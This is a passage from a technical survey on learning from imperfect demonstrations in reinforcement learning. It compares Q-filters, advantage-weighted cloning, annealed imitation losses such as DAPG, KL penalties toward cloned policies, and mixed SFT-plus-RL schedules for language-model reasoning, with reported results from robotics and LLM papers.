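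The new comparison introduces what Bøhn and colleagues call a credit assignment problem, because the filter now evaluates the controller's entire future behavior but copies only its next action. It may reject a good action because the controller would act badly later, or accept a poor one because the controller would act well later. The right side of the inequality still comes from the learner's own critic, so an overrated action can switch off the cloning loss too early, as before.

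Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2021), in *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning*, kept the filter unchanged but used a different demonstrator. After each episode, a path planner searches the states that the robot arm visited for a shorter route through them and stores it as a demonstration. The demonstrations can therefore improve along with the learner. On the hardest of three obstacle-avoidance tasks, this raised the success rate of a learner based on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient from 68% to 92%. The planner assumes that the arm can move safely between neighboring states, which isn't always true. The learner also collided more often during training than learners without a planner. Luo and colleagues didn't test the filter separately, so it isn't clear how much it helped with the planner's mistakes.

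### Filtering the recordings before cloning

A critic can also remove bad actions from the data once, before cloning begins. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *GR-RL* at ByteDance to teach a two-armed robot to lace a shoe. Even experienced operators hesitate and miss the eyelet when they control the robot remotely, and a policy cloned from their recordings learns to do the same.

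The team first trained a critic on the recordings, with a reward only for finishing successfully. Most recordings ended in success, so the critic had few failures to learn from. To add more, people marked the frames where the operator had to retry. The team then cut a copy of the recording at each marked frame and labeled that copy a failure. A successful recording with three retries produced three extra failures.

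The critic's values run from 0 to 1 and can be read as progress on the task. When the lace misses the eyelet, the value drops suddenly. The filtering rule discards a recorded action if the values fall by more than a threshold δ over a short window starting at that action. The policy then clones the remaining actions.

Unlike the Q-filter, this rule compares the demonstrator's progress at one moment with its progress shortly afterwards. The comparison involves no actor, so an actor's preference for overrated actions can't bias it. But nothing replaces the actions the rule discards. The Q-filter's learner can still learn from the policy gradient in states where it stops copying, while a clone has less data there.

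Cloning all the recordings gave a success rate of 45.7%. Filtering raised it to 61.6%, mostly by reducing failures at threading the eyelet. Adding left-right mirror images of the recordings raised it to 72.7%, and reinforcement learning on the robot raised it to 83.3%. The team kept the human recordings out of the training data in that last stage because the robot smooths its commands before carrying them out, so the recorded actions no longer matched what it did.

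Li and colleagues also tried a simpler model that predicts what fraction of a successful recording has elapsed, but it often missed failures of a few millimeters. It also barely responded when the robot deliberately put the lace down to get a better grip, whereas the critic's value jumped. A filter needs to recognize that such a step backwards is useful, even though it can look like a mistake.

Filtering may mainly speed up learning. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) creates demonstrations of a hard task by reversing recordings of an easy one, then trains a policy over six rounds. Skipping the critic's filter in the first two rounds cut the success rate after the second round from 77.5% to 50% on inserting a rod, and from 100% to 82.5% on stacking. Once the filter was back in use, the final success rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across four tasks. The filter also sped up learning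 on the three-block task.

When the recordings are already good, filtering can hurt. In *STEAM*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) score each frame by how quickly the task is advancing and label the high-scoring frames for the policy, without deleting the rest. They label the top 80% of expert frames as good, so a fifth count as inferior however skilled the expert was. On a short pick-and-place task with 50 clean demonstrations, this did slightly worse than plain cloning, which succeeded 63.8% of the time. Adding the robot's own attempts, which included real failures for the scores to identify, raised success to 80%.

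The scores also have to be fine-grained enough. On towel folding, a version that scored motion only as forward or backward reached 27.3%, below plain cloning's 33.3%, while one with 32 levels reached 92.3%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, report what looks like a clear case of wrongful filtering. Their value model estimates from camera images how many seconds remain until a task is done. They used it to remove low-quality segments from recordings of four robot tasks, then trained one policy on all four and tested it 20 times on each:

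| Task | All recordings | Filtered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Putting bread in a basket | 30% | 70% |
| Serving a steak with a spatula | 70% | 75% |
| Moving a box with two arms | 0% | 25% |
| Putting a box in a drawer | 40% | 0% |

The average rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, but the drawer task went from eight successes to none. Huang and colleagues think the filter discarded useful segments because the cameras couldn't show whether the grip was firm or the box was lined up with the drawer. The operators' actions were probably right for reasons that were missing from the value model's input.

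The same value model worked much better on the drawer task when its estimates were part of the reward for reinforcement learning on the recordings. The resulting policy, trained only for the drawer task, succeeded 90% of the time. Its reward also included success labels from human operators, which could outweigh the model's mistakes, and a low estimate didn't permanently remove any segment from training.

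## Weighting demonstrations by estimated advantage instead of filtering them

Weighted cloning multiplies the cloning loss for each demonstrated action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's estimated advantage and β is a positive constant called the temperature. An action with an advantage of zero gets a weight of 1, better actions get larger weights, and worse actions get smaller ones. The weight is always positive, so every demonstrated action still counts, whereas a filter ignores even an action just below its cutoff.

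### Where the exponential comes from

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR), derived this weight by looking for the policy that improves most on the demonstrator without moving far from it. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. For a single state, the problem is

maximize Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a), subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖μ) = Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ), measures how far the new policy π is from the demonstrator's policy μ. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite if π ever takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

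The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price β per unit of divergence, and maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a) − β Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) )

with the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives A(s,a) − β log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) = c, where c is the same for every action in the state. Rearranging,

π\*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( A(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

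where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A tight limit on divergence means a large β, which keeps π\* close to the demonstrator.

Nobody can write down μ for a human, so the learner can't compute π\* directly. Instead it trains a network π to match π\*, by minimizing KL(π\*‖π). That amounts to maximizing the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from π\*, which is the same as an average over the demonstrator's actions with weights exp(A/β)/Z. The recordings are already samples of the demonstrator's actions, so the learner can simply maximize

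Σ exp( A(s,a)/β ) log π(a|s)

over the recorded pairs. Without the weight, this is ordinary behavior cloning.

The last formula leaves out Z(s), which affects only how much states count relative to one another. Estimating Z(s) can lower performance. When Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimated it from ten sampled actions in *AWAC*, success rates on three tasks with a simulated robot hand fell from 98%, 95% and 54% to 84%, 0% and 0%.

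The derivation also assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the demonstrator. This is a fair approximation only while the two policies stay close, which is another reason for the limit.

### The weights in numbers

The table compares the weights with a hard filter that copies an action if its estimated advantage is positive. The good action's true advantage is +0.2 and the poor action's is −0.2.

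| Case | Estimated advantage | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor action, correct estimate | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | Ignore |
| Good action, correct estimate | +0.2 | 1.22 | 7.4 | Copy |
| Good action, estimate 0.5 too low | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | Ignore |
| Good action, estimate 0.5 too high | +0.7 | 2.0 | 1,097 | Copy |

Suppose the demonstrator takes the two actions equally often in some state and the estimates are correct. The trained policy then takes the good action 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

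Underestimating a good action's advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by exp(−0.5/β), which is 0.61 at a temperature of β = 1. The learner still copies the action, but less strongly, whereas the hard filter discards it. At β = 0.1, the same error multiplies the weight by 0.007, so the learner effectively ignores the action too. Soft weights protect against a mistaken critic only if the temperature is high compared with the critic's errors, and a high temperature also makes the learner copy more of the demonstrator's real mistakes.

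Overestimates cause a problem that the hard filter doesn't have. At β = 0.1, the overrated action in the last row counts as much as 148 good actions with correct estimates. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weights.

### Estimating the advantage from returns or from a critic

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) estimates the advantage of a recorded action by taking the return that followed it and subtracting V(s), a learned average of the returns from that state. It has no critic that rates actions, and both of its training steps are ordinary supervised learning. On fixed datasets of a million steps from trained simulated robots, the resulting policies performed about as well as, or better than, the policies that produced the data.

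A single return mixes skill with luck, though. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR), give an example with two slot machines. One pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded plays are on the first machine. AWR prefers that machine at any temperature, because its wins of 1 get the largest weights and its losses merely get small ones. At β = 0.1, the copy gambles 73% of the time, more than the demonstrator did. With a perfect critic, which values the machines at 0.5 and 0.9, the copy would pick the better one about 96% of the time. (At β = 1 even the perfect critic's weights aren't strong enough to outvote the two-to-one majority in the data.)

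AWAC, short for advantage weighted actor critic, trains a critic with the Bellman update and measures each advantage against the current policy. As the learner improves, a demonstrated action has to be better to get the same weight. AWAC stores the learner's own experience in the same buffer as the demonstrations and weights it by the same rule, so it doesn't need labels showing which actions came from a person.

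Ashvin Nair had seen an untrained critic ruin a cloned actor when he led the work on the Q-filter. The same thing happened in the AWAC experiments with a simulated running robot, where a standard actor-critic learner that started from a cloned actor got worse as soon as it began to practice, and then did about as well as one that started from scratch.

For each hand task, Nair, Gupta and colleagues had 25 human demonstrations, 500 episodes from a policy cloned from those demonstrations, and a reward only for finishing. AWAC learned to turn a pen in 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of practice. It also learned to open a door and move a ball, which the other methods largely failed to do in the time allowed. On three real robot tasks, it improved steadily with practice, while a learner that added a cloning loss to the usual policy gradient improved slowly or not at all.

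They set β manually, to 0.3 for the hand tasks and 1 for simulated walking and running. They say that choosing how far to let the policy move from the data remains difficult.

### Neglecting an action or pursuing another

A weighted cloning loss pushes the learner only toward actions in the data, which were taken by a demonstrator or an earlier version of the learner. If the critic underrates a demonstrated action, the learner imitates it too little. Its behavior in that state then depends on any other actions recorded there and on what the network has learned from similar states.

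A Q-filter combined with a policy gradient does push it that way. In the gripper example from the previous section, the actor stopped copying the demonstrator's 0.6 and began to follow the critic's slope. That slope can lead to commands that nobody has tried, where extrapolation error is likely to be worst. The same critic error can therefore do more damage, but an accurate critic can also lead the actor to better commands than any in the data.

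Weighted cloning can still average recorded actions into one that nobody took. Suppose half the recorded gripper commands are 0.6, with an advantage of −0.2, and half are 0.2, with an advantage of +0.2. An actor trained on squared error at β = 1 learns to output the weighted mean, 0.36. That may be harmless here, but if the two commands steered left and right around an obstacle, following the mean could cause a collision. A policy that can represent several separate choices avoids this, and CRR uses one with five components.

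*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows small departures from the recorded actions, which plain weighting would rule out. A second policy improves each recorded action within a limited neighborhood, and the learner then does weighted cloning of the improved actions.

CRR makes it possible to separate the choice between hard and soft from the presence of a policy gradient. Its loss is f · log π(a|s), where f is either exp(A/β), capped at 20, or a binary filter that equals 1 if A is positive and 0 otherwise. To estimate A, the learner subtracts the critic's average value for several of the actor's own actions from its value for the recorded one. The binary form is essentially the Q-filter without the policy gradient. Wang and colleagues compared both forms with plain cloning and with D4PG, a policy gradient method that uses the same kind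 of critic and no cloning loss:

| Task | Cloning | Policy gradient | Exponential weights | Binary filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 386 | 855 | 664 | 860 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 417 | 939 | 901 | 936 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 1 | 586 | 412 |
| Humanoid, corridor | 220 | 4 | 918 | 484 |
| Rodent, timed double tap | 325 | 16 | 543 | 615 |

All four methods learned from fixed recordings with no practice, so the policy gradient could move toward an overrated action without any trial to correct the estimate. It still did very well on the simple bodies, probably because the recordings covered most of what those bodies could do. On the humanoid, which has far more possible actions, it did no better than random. Both forms of CRR beat plain cloning in all five rows.

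These recordings came from learning agents at various stages of training, not from people, and included many failures. The CRR scores are also partly due to using the critic to reweight several actions proposed by the trained policy each time the agent acts.

### Hard against soft

The usual complaint about hard filters is that they make training unstable. Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (*SCAPE*, 2021) taught robot hands to hold fragile objects, starting from 25 demonstrations in which the gripper closed without regard for breakage. They used the Q-filter to keep the learner from copying the crushing grip. They report that the filter made learning safer, but that its yes-or-no decisions tend to produce oscillating gradients that keep the policy from converging.

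The arithmetic supports them. If the estimated advantage wavers between +0.05 and −0.05, a hard filter switches the whole cloning loss on and off, while a weight at β = 1 moves only between 1.05 and 0.95. In SCAPE, however, Kim and colleagues kept the filter. Once the learner's success rate passed a threshold, it stopped imitating the demonstrations and imitated its own past experience instead. Their results therefore don't show that soft weights would have fixed the problem. (SPReD, the method in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, goes further and scales soft weights by the critic's uncertainty.)

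The CRR experiments are a more direct test, and neither form was better on every task. The binary filter did better on the simpler bodies. Wang and colleagues think a few good examples are enough to learn from there, and that the exponential form copies too many poor ones. On the humanoid running task, the binary filter kept only 10% to 12% of the recorded actions, which may have been too few to learn such a complicated movement. A stricter version, which required the recorded action to beat the best of the actor's sampled actions instead of their average, kept 2% to 5% and scored 226, below plain cloning. On four robot arm tasks, the two forms did about equally well.

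Wang and colleagues also found that as the policy improved during training, the critic increasingly overrated inferior recorded actions relative to the policy's own, so CRR copied more of them. Bøhn and colleagues had found the opposite bias, toward the actor's actions. One likely reason is that their actor followed the critic's gradient, which pushed it toward overrated actions, whereas CRR's actor only imitates recorded actions.

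Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, argue for a hard choice between actions. A person watches the robot and steps in when it goes wrong, and both the person's actions and the robot's go into one buffer. For each state drawn from the buffer, the critic compares the recorded action with the actor's current one, and the actor imitates whichever has the higher value. If the actor's own action has the higher value, the target is the actor's current output, so imitation doesn't change the actor.

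One objection to soft weights is that they never reach zero, so old actions keep influencing a policy that has already surpassed them. In the gripper example, the weighted mean was 0.36, whereas a hard rule would have chosen the better command, 0.2. At β = 0.1 the mean would be 0.21, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the temperature. In AWAC, the old actions' influence also weakens as the policy improves, because their advantages fall.

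The basic form of Max-Q selective imitation amounts to the Q-filter's cloning loss without a policy gradient. The robot can still surpass the person because it adds noise to its own actions during practice and imitates the variants that score better. Its critic learns from the returns observed after each short sequence of actions, so a successful human correction gets full credit immediately.

Starting from 20 demonstrations, a real robot using the method learned to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a computer with 99% success in 30 minutes. HIL-SERL, an established system that also learns from human interventions, took about 5 hours to reach 100%. But Wang and Wang changed several things at once. A version without action sequences reached 96% in an hour, so the sequences account for some of the speed. The ablations they plan to report include a comparison with advantage weighting, tests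 of the critic, and a test of how often the actor's own action is selected. Until those results exist, the experiment is only weak evidence for the hard choice, though it is good evidence for the system as a whole. They also acknowledge that noisy value estimates early in training can make the method select the wrong target, and they average several critics to reduce this problem.

Both sides assume that the critic's estimate should determine how much each action counts in the loss. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) instead trains the policy on all the data with the advantage as an extra input, then steers it toward high-advantage actions when it acts.

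### How well weighted cloning uses a good critic

A learner that stays with recorded actions may not make full use of its critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured this effect by training critics first and then deriving policies from them in different ways. These included AWR's weighting and a policy gradient with a cloning loss, which is similar to the Q-filter's learner without the filter. They tuned the strength of imitation separately for each case and did 15,488 training runs in all.

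The policy gradient with cloning matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. The largest gap was on a simulated walker, where it scored 193 against 94. They suggest three reasons:

- AWR's actions stay within the range that the recorded ones span, while the gradient can climb to better ones a little outside it.
- At low temperatures a few recorded actions dominate the training, and the policy overfits to them.
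- Every weight is positive. If each recorded state is unique, as is common with continuous readings, a flexible network can in theory learn to reproduce every recorded action however small its weight, which is plain cloning again.

Because of the third reason, the weights matter less than the two-action example suggests. A low weight reduces a poor action's influence only if the network must trade that action off against others, either in the same state or in states it treats as similar.

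Park and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should use value-weighted cloning may be too strong when the data come from a competent demonstrator. The walker's recordings came from policies built to explore, so they contained little worth copying. On a simulated kitchen task, the gap was only 86 to 80. The tests also don't isolate cases where the critic is wrong and the demonstrator is right, which is where AWR's limited use of the critic could help. Still, the policy gradient kept its lead on some tasks with small datasets, where the critics were far from perfect.

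The right temperature also depends on the critic. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, combined AWR with four kinds of critic and tried 64 settings of temperature and learning rate for each. In a maze, 66% of the settings came within a tenth of the best result for one critic, but only 3% did for another. On a robot arm task called Scene, the figures were 3% for the first critic and 47% for the second. A β tuned on one task may therefore not work well on another.

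*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) weights demonstrated actions by the advantage itself, without the exponential. An action with a negative advantage therefore gets a negative weight, which trains the learner to avoid it. This removes the protection that positive weights give, although a separate cloning loss still pulls the learner toward every demonstrated action. In one test, many agents had to reach goals on a shared map, and the demonstrator was a strong planner that could see the whole map. Training with the cloning loss alone did better than adding the advantage term on three of four kinds of map. On warehouse maps, the agents reached 1.47 goals per step with cloning alone and 1.02 with the advantage term.

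Nesterova and colleagues blame instability and the difficulty of writing a reward for coordination. Their reward was 1 for each move toward an agent's own goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that steps aside to let another pass gets a reward of 0 for that move, so the critic may score it as a mistake even when the planner's choice was correct.

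## Imitation losses that fade on a schedule

Filters and advantage weights use value estimates to decide how much to copy. Annealing instead follows a fixed schedule. The weight of the imitation loss shrinks after every round of training, so the learner stops copying the demonstrator even if nothing has shown that its own actions are better. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) used the best-known version, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), to train a simulated five-fingered hand.

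### The fading term in DAPG

DAPG begins with behavior cloning and then switches to a policy gradient. In each iteration the learner runs its current policy for a batch of attempts, estimates the advantage of every action it took, and makes the better ones more likely. DAPG adds a second sum for the demonstrations:

g = Σ_own ∇log π(a|s) · A(s,a) + Σ_demo ∇log π(a|s) · w

w = λ₀ λ₁^k · max A(s′,a′)

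Here k is the iteration number, and the maximum is the largest advantage among the actions in the current batch. Rajeswaran and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.1 and λ₁ to 0.95. Each demonstrated action therefore starts with a tenth of the weight of the best action in the batch, and that fraction halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 iterations. Each iteration is 200 two-second attempts, so the half-life is about an hour and a half of robot time.

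DAPG gives all demonstrated actions the same weight, which shrinks during training. Weighting each action by its advantage would be more natural, but DAPG has no Q-function to rate actions that the policy didn't take, and estimating their advantages would need extra trials or assumptions. The argument for shrinking the weight is that the demonstrator's actions are at least as good as the policy's at first, but once the policy has caught up, copying them would only bias the gradient.

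The demonstrations stay in use after cloning because different parts of them become useful at different stages of training. A policy cloned from the hammering demonstrations could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Once practice has made the grasp reliable, the demonstrations can still guide the swing.

### Results on simulated and real hands

Each of the four tasks had 25 successful demonstrations. A person recorded the demonstrations for three tasks in virtual reality with a motion-capture glove. The fourth task, turning a pen in the hand, was difficult to record because the glove gave no touch feedback, so its demonstrations came from a policy trained for a long time on a detailed reward.

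DAPG received a reward only for completing the task. The table compares it with the same policy gradient trained without demonstrations but with a hand-designed reward for partial progress. The last column gives the share of the initial λ₀ that remained when DAPG reached 90% success.

| Task | DAPG, iterations | DAPG, hours | No demonstrations, hours | Share of λ₀ left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball to a target | 52 | 5.8 | 98 | 7% |
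| Hammering a nail | 55 | 6.1 | 50 | 6% |
| Opening a door | 42 | 4.7 | 16 | 12% |
| Turning a pen | 30 | 3.3 | 96 | 21% |

With the completion-only reward and no demonstrations, the policy gradient learned only the pen task, and that took 322 hours. DAPG also clearly beat DDPGfD, a version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient that keeps demonstrations in its replay buffer. (Rajeswaran and colleagues say that DAPG learned the ball task almost 30 times faster than a learner without demonstrations. By their own table the ratio is 17, and it is the pen task that comes close to 30.)

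These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show what fading the imitation loss adds. Rajeswaran and colleagues say only that performance wasn't very sensitive to λ₀ and λ₁.

The speedup was smaller on real hardware. For *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving a robot's fingers by hand, and describe them as slow and suboptimal. DAPG cut the time to learn to turn a valve from 7.4 hours without demonstrations to 3.0, and the time to learn to flip a box from 4.1 hours to 1.5. Both learners had a detailed reward, so the one without demonstrations had an easier problem than in the simulated tasks that rewarded only completion.

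### What the schedule decides

Suppose a state has two possible actions, and the learner estimates that the one the demonstrator didn't take is better by g. If the data contain one demonstrated action for each time the policy visits the state, the two sums in the DAPG gradient balance when the policy takes the demonstrated action with probability w/g. If w is larger than g, the policy always takes the demonstrated action.

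Suppose the largest advantage in each batch stays at 2, so that w starts at 0.2, and g is 0.5. If the policy settles at each stage, it takes the demonstrated action 40% of the time at first, 20% after 13.5 iterations, 10% after 27 and 5% after about 40. The fade proceeds at the same pace whether the estimate is right and the fade is removing a mistake, or the estimate is wrong and the fade is overriding a better action. The learner could discover the error by taking the demonstrated action and seeing what follows, but by about iteration 40 it does so only once in 20 visits.

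An action that looks better by 0.5 gets some use from the start, but one that looks better by 0.02 isn't used until w drops below 0.02, after about 45 iterations. The schedule therefore delays small estimated improvements longer than large ones, regardless of how doubtful the estimates are.

If the imitation loss faded faster, the policy would follow its value estimates before it had enough experience to correct them. Without any fade, the policy in this example would keep making the demonstrator's mistake 40% of the time.

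In *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of fading the imitation term on the ball task. Their learner, SOIL, ignores the recorded actions. It trains a model on its own experience to infer which action leads from one state to the next, and copies the inferred actions with a DAPG-style term. Fading that term with λ₁ = 0.99, which halves its weight every 69 iterations, worked considerably better than keeping the weight constant. They conclude that the demonstrations help early exploration but start to hurt as the policy becomes better than them.

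In the SOIL experiments, the starting weight also needed careful tuning, since both small and large values hurt performance. That seems to conflict with what Rajeswaran and colleagues report. The results may differ because the SOIL formula leaves out the largest-advantage factor, which automatically scales the imitation term to the size of the rewards.

In another experiment, the demonstrator's actions were wrong for the learner almost everywhere. Radosavovic and colleagues kept the original recordings but made the learner's hand 16 or 32 times heavier, removed two or three of its fingers, or replaced the ball with another object such as a banana. A heavier hand needs more force for the same movement, so the recorded commands no longer produce the recorded motion. DAPG's schedule still starts the imitation loss at the same weight. DAPG did worse than SOIL in every case, and SOIL did better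 because it changed the actions the learner copied.

### Fading by measured performance

The fade can also depend on results. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides practice into blocks, each controlled by either an expert or the learner. The expert's share of the blocks grows while its blocks outperform the learner's by more than a set margin and shrinks otherwise. The learner imitates the expert only on the expert's blocks, so imitation fades as that share shrinks. This guards against imitation fading too early, but because the comparison averages over whole blocks, an expert that is better overall keeps its share even in states where it errs. The strength of imitation also still has to be set for each benchmark, because copying a mediocre expert can hold the learner back.

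*UniBYD* (2025), a method for robot hands, combines the two approaches. It rewards resemblance to a human demonstration at a fixed weight until the learner meets a time or performance criterion, then shifts weight toward a reward for success.

Other learners gradually reduce how often they take the demonstrator's action during training. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a language model write a simple program for each of several grid puzzles. The learner follows the program's advice with probability ε/2, moves at random with probability ε/2 and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. It therefore follows the advice less often as ε shrinks.

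A fade of this kind limits the demonstrator's future influence but doesn't undo what the learner has already learned from it. When Kadkol and Wong first trained the critic on the program's actions, it tended to prefer those actions, including the wrong ones, and had to unlearn that preference during practice. Their alternative estimates only how promising each state is under the program's behavior and gives every action in that state the same starting value, so the learner begins with no preference to unlearn. Even when they replaced parts of the program with random moves, this learner still learned faster than an unaided one.

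### Penalizing divergence from a cloned policy

DAPG's imitation term applies only in recorded states. A related method first trains a clone and then subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the learner's policy differs from it:

r(s,a) − α · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) )

Here π₀ is the clone and α, usually a constant, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty extends the demonstrator's influence to every state the learner visits, but in states the recordings don't cover, it pulls the learner toward the clone's extrapolation of what the demonstrator would have done.

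Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the clone's predicted uncertainty can be lowest where it has the least data. For continuous commands, a clone usually outputs a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Training fits the variance to the recorded actions, but the data don't constrain it away from the demonstrations. On a door-opening task with a simulated hand, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

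The penalty pulls an action a toward the clone's mean μ₀ with strength α(a − μ₀)/σ₀², so the pull is stronger when the variance σ₀² is smaller. If the learner's command is 0.3 away from the mean and α is 1, the pull is 30 at a variance of 0.01 and 300 at a variance of 0.001. As the variance approaches zero, the pull grows without limit. The critic's gradient then has almost no effect on the update, which can be large enough to destabilize training.

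To confirm this, Rudner and colleagues fixed a clone's mean at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and returns stagnated or collapsed. The numbers overflowed at variances below 0.001.

Setting a minimum variance stops the explosion, but it doesn't identify where the clone's mean is unreliable. Extra regularization failed to prevent the collapse, and an ensemble of clones prevented it only partly. A Gaussian process did work. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as a new state becomes less similar to the recorded ones, so the penalty stays strong near the demonstrations and weakens elsewhere.

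Their cleanest test used the door task again. The versions of the clone differed only in their variance, and they shared a mean that succeeded about 80% of the time by itself. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policies reached at most 20% success and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, they reached nearly 100%. So even a good clone could harm training if its uncertainty was poorly estimated. The Gaussian process roughly quadrupled the computing time per training epoch with 15,000 recorded steps, but increased it by only about a third with 1,000.

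The repaired penalty relaxes where the demonstrator's action is unknown, which a clock can't do. But it makes no judgment about whether a known action was good, so a mistake that the demonstrator made consistently would still get a narrow variance and a strong pull. (A pessimistic imitator, which is cautious when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, is another candidate for the reference policy.)

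### Schedules in language-model training

The same choice comes up when developers train language models to reason. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model is behavior cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems itself and is rewarded for correct answers. The common algorithm, GRPO, has no critic. It samples several answers to one question and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled.

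Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, mix the two losses in a method called CHORD:

L = (1 − μ) L_RL + μ L_SFT

In the main comparison of schedules, the imitation loss's weight μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps and then stays there. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. Another variant fixes μ at 0.1 and gives each expert token a separate weight p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. This weight is largest at p = 0.5 and nearly vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1.

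The math scores below come from a 7-billion-parameter model and the tool-use scores from a 3-billion-parameter one. Both learned from solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
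| CHORD, fading μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, fixed μ with token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

Without token weights, every fixed μ did worse than the fading one, and some did worse than reinforcement learning alone. But after training with the fading μ, the model still wrote solutions about as long as the expert's. Its math solutions averaged 6,081 tokens, compared with 6,132 for the expert and 659 for the original model. The version with token weights averaged 2,444. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of reasoning, the fading version scored 43.3, below the 45.8 of reinforcement learning alone.

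On the tool-use task, the team also tried setting the imitation weight μ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero if that was negative. This adaptive schedule still needs tuning, because the score depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 scored 78.1, slightly better than the fixed schedule, while 0.7 scored 75.6, worse than using no expert data during reinforcement learning. When half the answers are correct, μ is already zero with the lower threshold but still 0.2 with the higher one.

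*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) fades imitation separately for each question. Its method, LUFFY, puts one expert solution into a group with seven of the model's own attempts and computes all the advantages together. The expert solutions are all correct, so each earns a reward of 1. If all seven attempts fail, the group's average is 1/8 and the expert's advantage is 0.875. If four succeed, the advantage falls to 0.375, and if all seven do, it is zero. The model therefore copies the expert most on questions it can't yet answer. Unlike DAPG's fixed schedule, this fade depends on how well the model does on each question. However, LUFFY scores whole solutions, so it can't single out a bad step in a correct one.

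LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Simply adding a supervised loss to reinforcement learning gave 40.1.

Results may depend on what is faded as well as how fast. *PACT* (2026) trains models to use tools over several turns. Shortening the supervised part of the expert's reasoning one meaningful segment at a time gave a score of 33.21, compared with 30.60 for constant supervision. Shortening it by token count instead gave 29.86, worse than constant supervision. For the tool calls, fading the loss weight beat a fixed weight by only 0.39 points.

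Later work has undercut the case for mixing the two losses at all. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two software bugs that had weakened the fine-tuned models in several of these comparisons. The more serious one silently discarded much of the training signal in each update. With both bugs fixed, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on the six math benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method and 46.3 for LUFFY when they reran it. On three tests outside mathematics, however, one mixed method scored higher, 62.5 to 59.9.

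They didn't rerun CHORD. Its team fine-tuned with LLaMA-Factory, which has one of the bugs and, under some settings, the other. CHORD's two versions beat the two-stage method by 0.9 to 4.1 points on the math tests, but that lead may disappear in a corrected comparison.

On the corrected numbers, an abrupt switch from imitation to reward did better than the gradual and adaptive alternatives Limozin and colleagues examined. But their expert solutions came from a far stronger model, and the dataset's makers had removed those with wrong final answers. When demonstrations are that good, there is little risk in copying them fully before training on reward. Robot demonstrations are often much worse, so a direct comparison between a schedule and a Q-filter, such as the one made with the learner TD3fG, is more informative for robots.

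## Letting the critic choose which action to execute

Some learners keep a cloned policy alongside the actor. Both propose an action at each step, and the learner uses the critic's values to choose which one to execute. A single wrong value estimate can therefore override the demonstrator immediately. With filters, weights and schedules, a wrong estimate affects behavior only gradually, because these methods change what the learner copies during training.

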